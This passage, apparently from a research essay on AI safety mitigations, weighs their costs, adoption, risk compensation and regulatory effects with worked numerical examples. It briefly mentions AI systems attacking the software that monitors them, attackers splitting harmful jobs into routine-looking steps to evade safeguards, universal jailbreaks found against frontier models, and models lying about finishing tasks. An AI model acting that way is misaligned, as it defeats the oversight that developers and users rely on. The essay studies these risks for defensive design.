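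Shah also thought 3 percent of computing was too much. Ten people would be 1 percent of about 1,000 researchers, and Shah lowered their likely share of computing to 0.3 percent because such a company would value their work less. According to another reply, 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, before breaking the promise. A participant who had argued for the higher figure answered that the ten could justify much of their work, such as monitoring internal use, on other grounds.

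Anthropic's latest classifiers account for roughly 1 percent of the cost of running a model, which would fit within Shlegeris's budget but not Shah's. The comparison is loose, because the budgets are shares of all a company's computing. But Shah thought a team could do useful safety work with 0.3 percent, so the two disagree more seriously about disrupting colleagues.

These are a few insiders' judgements rather than measurements, and one defender of the proposal thought that Shah was generalising too much from Google's complicated systems. Still, Microsoft reversed its own sign-in protection after it broke the sales team's software, which supports Shah's view. Ten employees with little influence would have been allowed even fewer mistakes.

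### Measures that satisfy outside pressure

Shlegeris returned to the subject in June 2026, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A common model of safety research assumes that a developer will give up a limited amount of usefulness and choose the measures that add the most safety within that limit. Shlegeris thinks this is reasonable when the people pressing for safety also choose the measures, as when valued employees threaten to resign unless the developer adopts the ones they specify.

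When the pressure to adopt a mitigation comes from regulators, the public or badly informed staff, the company installs whatever satisfies those people at the least cost to itself. The mitigation's price may then matter less than how easily outsiders can understand and verify it, and which groups happen to like it.

Suppose measure A costs a company €1 million a year and prevents 60 percent of the harm, but only the company's own engineers can tell whether it is working. Measure B costs €2 million a year and prevents 30 percent, and an auditor can check it in a day. The company gains nothing directly from either, but a regulator will fine it €5 million unless it installs something the regulator can check. Installing A wouldn't avoid the fine, so the company won't pay even €1 million for it. Installing B would, so the company pays €2 million for half the protection. It would still reject A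 at half the price, but might adopt it if outsiders had a good way to test it.

Under their voluntary commitments to the White House, more companies described what their models could do than published safety evaluations. In a reply to Shlegeris's 2025 post, a former OpenAI employee admitted that many policies safety advocates had promoted, including some of the employee's own, had little direct effect and were valuable mostly as costly signals of commitment.

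Shlegeris still advises researchers to avoid needless expense and inconvenience, and he thinks a few insiders could reduce risk substantially by installing cheap techniques. But he is less enthusiastic about that strategy than he was in 2025 and puts more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He has moved towards the first of Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax, which are to pay it and to reduce it.

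He also favours techniques that still work when a company installs them without much conviction. One reader worried that cheap techniques might not stay effective, because AI systems that become good at hacking could attack the software that monitors them. A mitigation may therefore be weaker two years after release than it was on the first day.

### Spending heavily on only the riskiest tasks

A deployer may not have to choose one level of protection for everything. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposes reserving very expensive, carefully vetted AI agents for the small fraction of tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic. The added cost is

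share of tasks × (cost multiple − 1)

If the vetted agents cost 100 times as much and handle 0.1 percent of the work, they add about 10 percent to the bill (0.001 × 99). If they handle 1 percent, they add 99 percent, so the proposal depends on keeping the list of tasks short.

Gooen suggests that companies could get better at recognising critical tasks, such as developing a frontier model or moving a major corporate database, and could also reorganise work so that fewer steps are dangerous. Many firms already let only a few trusted employees access the bank account, and everyone else has to send them a request.

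The amount of harm this prevents depends on what share comes from the chosen tasks. If those tasks account for 70 percent of the harm and the vetted agents prevent 90 percent of that, they prevent 63 percent overall, compared with 40 percent for a deployer that adopts the light mitigation. If the tasks account for only 30 percent, the vetted agents prevent 27 percent overall. Gooen acknowledges that risk could be spread across too many tasks for the idea to work, but doesn't expect this. Deliberate attackers are a harder problem, because they can break a harmful job into steps that each look routine and never reach the vetted agents.

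One commenter replied that companies already run classifiers on every prompt. According to the discussion of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, those classifiers mostly refuse dangerous questions, while the proposal concerns legitimate work that has to go right, such as changes to a database that a nuclear weapons programme depends on.

Concentrating the spending lowers *c* but does nothing about the externality. Gooen expects that customers would already pay 100 times the price for some of their most important tasks, but these would presumably be the tasks that matter most to the customers themselves. A company might pay for a vetted agent to move its own payroll records but not to check whether its chatbot is helping someone defraud strangers.

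### Whether a light measure gives false assurance

A light mitigation could do harm by making a system seem safer than it is, as Digregorio and colleagues found with the "safe mode" labels on tools for opening model files.

Deployers who trust a mitigation too much may do more of the risky activity, and it takes a smaller increase to cancel the benefit of a weaker mitigation. If a mitigation prevents 40 percent of harm, a deployer who then does 67 percent more of the activity brings total harm back to where it started, since 0.60 × 1.67 is about 1. If it prevents 90 percent, the deployer would have to do ten times as much. Even so, a two-thirds increase would be a large response to one filter.

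*Quotes*, a collection of arguments about how AI safety work can backfire, includes a more fundamental objection. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem with it, but they may deploy it despite more obscure problems. Solving the visible problems then brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. This conflicts with Shlegeris's point about outside pressure. A measure that outsiders can easily understand is more likely to be adopted, but it may address a problem that would have delayed deployment anyway.

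The objection applies mainly to decisions about whether to deploy at all. The travel agency was going to run its chatbot with or without a filter, and so were most of the deployers in the seven cases. The objection applies better to a company deciding whether to release its most capable model. Anthropic's policy, for example, ties some releases to stronger protections, so better classifiers could allow an earlier release.

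Researchers can reduce false assurance by publishing how much a mitigation misses as prominently as how much it stops. Some light measures also help people see the danger. For example, Google's "block none" setting rates messages without blocking them.

### Whether companies spend safety gains on riskier systems

People may respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, which economists call *risk compensation*. *Notes on risk compensation* cites the best-known claim, from a 1975 study by Peltzman, that American drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect. But the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race.

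An AI company could do the same by building or releasing more powerful systems. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a formula that makes the mechanism clear:

safety = *A* × (safety spending)^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* measures how productive safety spending is, α measures how quickly safety improves as spending rises, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1 and a breakthrough doubles *A*, a company can double its system's performance and keep it just as safe without spending more on safety.

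Whether companies respond to a safety improvement by increasing performance depends on what has been limiting their performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of competing AI companies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that if companies have been limiting performance for safety's sake, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. If they are already building the most capable systems they can afford, they cannot increase performance in response, so any safety improvement reduces risk. In intermediate cases, small improvements may not reduce risk until safety becomes cheap enough for companies to reach that limit. A breakthrough can even raise total risk in the model, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely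 to hold in practice.

Competition isn't necessary for the effect. *Notes on risk compensation* imagines a single company that chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*, after others have done an amount *S* of safety work. The company maximises

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The first factor is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, where exp(*x*) means about 2.718 to the power *x*. The second is what the company gains if it avoids one, and *k* is how much the company prefers having no new AI to a catastrophe. Setting the derivative to zero gives *C* = *S* − *k* if *S* is larger than *k*.

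Let *k* be 1. With safety work *S* = 2, the company chooses capability *C* = 1, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−1/2), or 61 percent. Doubling *S* to 4 leads the company to choose *C* = 3, so the extra safety work lowers the probability to exp(−3/4), or 47 percent. But if the company can't build anything more capable than *C* = 1, the same doubling raises the probability to exp(−1/4), or 78 percent.

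In two other models, the result also depends on how much competitors are holding back. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper on states racing to deploy a risky technology, finds that risk compensation weakens or reverses safety gains when competitors aren't yet deploying the riskiest versions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the shared risk is low, but not if it is high. A mitigation that lowered the risk enough could therefore start a race.

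There is little evidence on how people behave in AI races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player game in which they could develop AI safely or unsafely. Their unsafe choices depended on their position in the race, not on the level of risk. If companies behave the same way, making AI safer wouldn't by itself make them more reckless, although they might still neglect safety when a rival pulls ahead. The game was simple and its players were individuals, so it is weak evidence about large companies.

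For reluctant deployers, risk compensation is probably a minor worry. A company that ignores a danger isn't holding anything back because of it, so extra safety gives it little reason to take more risk. One reply to *Notes on risk compensation* applied this point to the whole industry, arguing that AI companies showed little "meaningful restraint" and so safety work was straightforwardly good. The original author agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time but thought that could well change. The worry is more serious for a company that makes its releases conditional on safeguards, as Anthropic has done.

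Researchers can also choose safety work that is harder for companies to offset by taking more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends making systems that companies would deploy anyway much safer, without doing the same for more capable systems they are withholding because of the danger. A filter for today's customer service chatbots is a good example.

### Whether it lowers what regulators later require

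If researchers design a mitigation for the least willing deployers, lawmakers may conclude that this weaker mitigation is enough. Officials who see respected safety teams working on it could easily mistake a compromise for an expert recommendation.

A weak legal minimum could even make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it. The creator sets an initial level of safety, and the specialist then adds to it. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, and the two share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. The table applies the paper's formulas with an equal split of revenue and simple numbers for the other values.

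| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Creator must reach 0.6 and the final product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 1.0. A legal minimum of 0.9 for the specialist lowers safety to 0.9, because the creator can now do nothing and leave the specialist to meet the minimum. Stronger rules for both firms raise safety to 1.2 and leave both better off, because each can count on the other's contribution. In real markets the two firms also bargain over how to split the revenue, and customers may punish a creator who neglects safety, so the numbers only illustrate the incentive.

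The risk is a law that requires every business to install a lightweight filter but requires nothing of the companies that make the models. A travel agency could comply while the model behind its chatbot became easier to misuse.

On the other hand, it is easier to require a mitigation that already works, as browser makers did with Certificate Transparency and the EU did with marks on AI images. A weak mitigation can also be strengthened later, as when Microsoft made optional sign-in checks for administrators compulsory. But Microsoft could do this because it ran the service, whereas a researcher who publishes a free filter can't require deployers to adopt a stronger version.

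Researchers often cannot know what lawmakers would have done without the light measure. They can at least make a low standard harder to defend by stating how much harm the light measure fails to prevent and how much a stronger one would cost.

### What a mitigation paper should report

A deployer can't judge a mitigation from its blocking rate alone. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) recommends that evaluations of safeguards in scientific peer review also cover the human work a safeguard creates, the errors it introduces, who suffers from those errors, and how people change their behaviour once it is in use. This applies just as well to AI systems. Sophisticated users may learn to evade a safeguard while ordinary users still put up with its false positives.

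Together with the seven cases, this suggests that a paper should report:

- Strength at the settings the researchers recommend, including against attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. Gleave reports that testers at FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 within a week or two of starting.
- False positives for each important group of users as well as on average. PickleBall's average, for instance, hid its poor results on YOLO models.
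- Running costs on at least two systems, with the delay for the slowest requests as well as the typical one.
- The hours and skills that setup takes, and any special access it needs, such as a probe's access to the model's internal activity.
- What happens when the mitigation fails or someone configures it wrongly, and how quickly a deployer can recover. Public key pinning would have looked excellent in a test that left this out.
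- What an outsider can verify, which affects how much pressure regulators and customers can apply.
- Which exceptions deployers are likely to make, and how much strength remains after each.

The deployer should be able to turn these figures into its own costs. At a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, a business with 10,000 messages a month would have about 50 harmless ones blocked. If each one takes €4 of staff time, that comes to about €200 a month, which the manager can weigh against the benefit.

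Comparable figures could also raise *b*. Gleave suggests that many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about whether it had finished a task, but they can't see how models compare. If researchers published such comparisons, a company might win customers by adopting the better mitigation.

Papers almost never measure uptake and retention, though a small trial wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give a mitigation to 20 businesses, time the installation, and check after three months which ones still run it and with what exceptions. If 12 of the 20 had kept it intact, the true retention rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Even this wide range would distinguish a mitigation that most deployers keep from one that nearly all of them abandon, and researchers could learn what to fix from the deployers' reasons.

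### When to release a light default with a strong option

Researchers can sometimes offer both versions, with the light one on by default and the strong one optional. In the earlier case, 10 percent of deployers account for half of all harm and are willing to adopt the strong mitigation. If they do, and another 70 percent of deployers keep the light default, the two versions together prevent about 61 percent of harm, compared with 45 percent for the strong one alone and 36 percent for the light one alone.

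Some deployers who would have chosen the strong version may settle for the default instead. If all of them did, the total would fall to 36 percent, and the researchers would have done better to release only the strong version. In this example, offering both is worthwhile unless more than about 62 percent of the strong version's likely adopters (weighted by the harm they account for) settle for the default. Madrian and Shea found this kind of settling in their pension study.

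Releasing a light default alongside a strong version therefore makes most sense when the light version breaks almost nothing, the harm varies between uses, and the deployers with the most dangerous uses are easy to identify. The setup screen could ask what the system will do and recommend the strong version to anyone whose agent can spend money or delete files. The default should have a plain name such as "basic", with its miss rate next to it, because deployers who see a label like "safe" may not consider the strong version. A platform that can see how customers use its service could turn on the strong version for high-risk uses and let those customers opt out.

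Delaying the light version may be better if engineers can soon make the strong version's overhead small, as Anthropic's engineers did with its classifiers. But the delay leaves everyone unprotected, and researchers can't count on a similar reduction. If they release the light version first, they should build it so that an ordinary update can replace it with the strong one.

Offering both versions helps much less when a single failure would be catastrophic. If two of the twenty deployers adopt the strong mitigation, fourteen keep the light one and four have nothing, the chance of at least one failure is 43 percent, compared with 46 percent if sixteen have the light one and four have nothing. In that situation, researchers should present the light version as a stopgap and put most of their effort into making the strong one cheap enough and easy enough to check that a regulator or platform could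 require it of all twenty.
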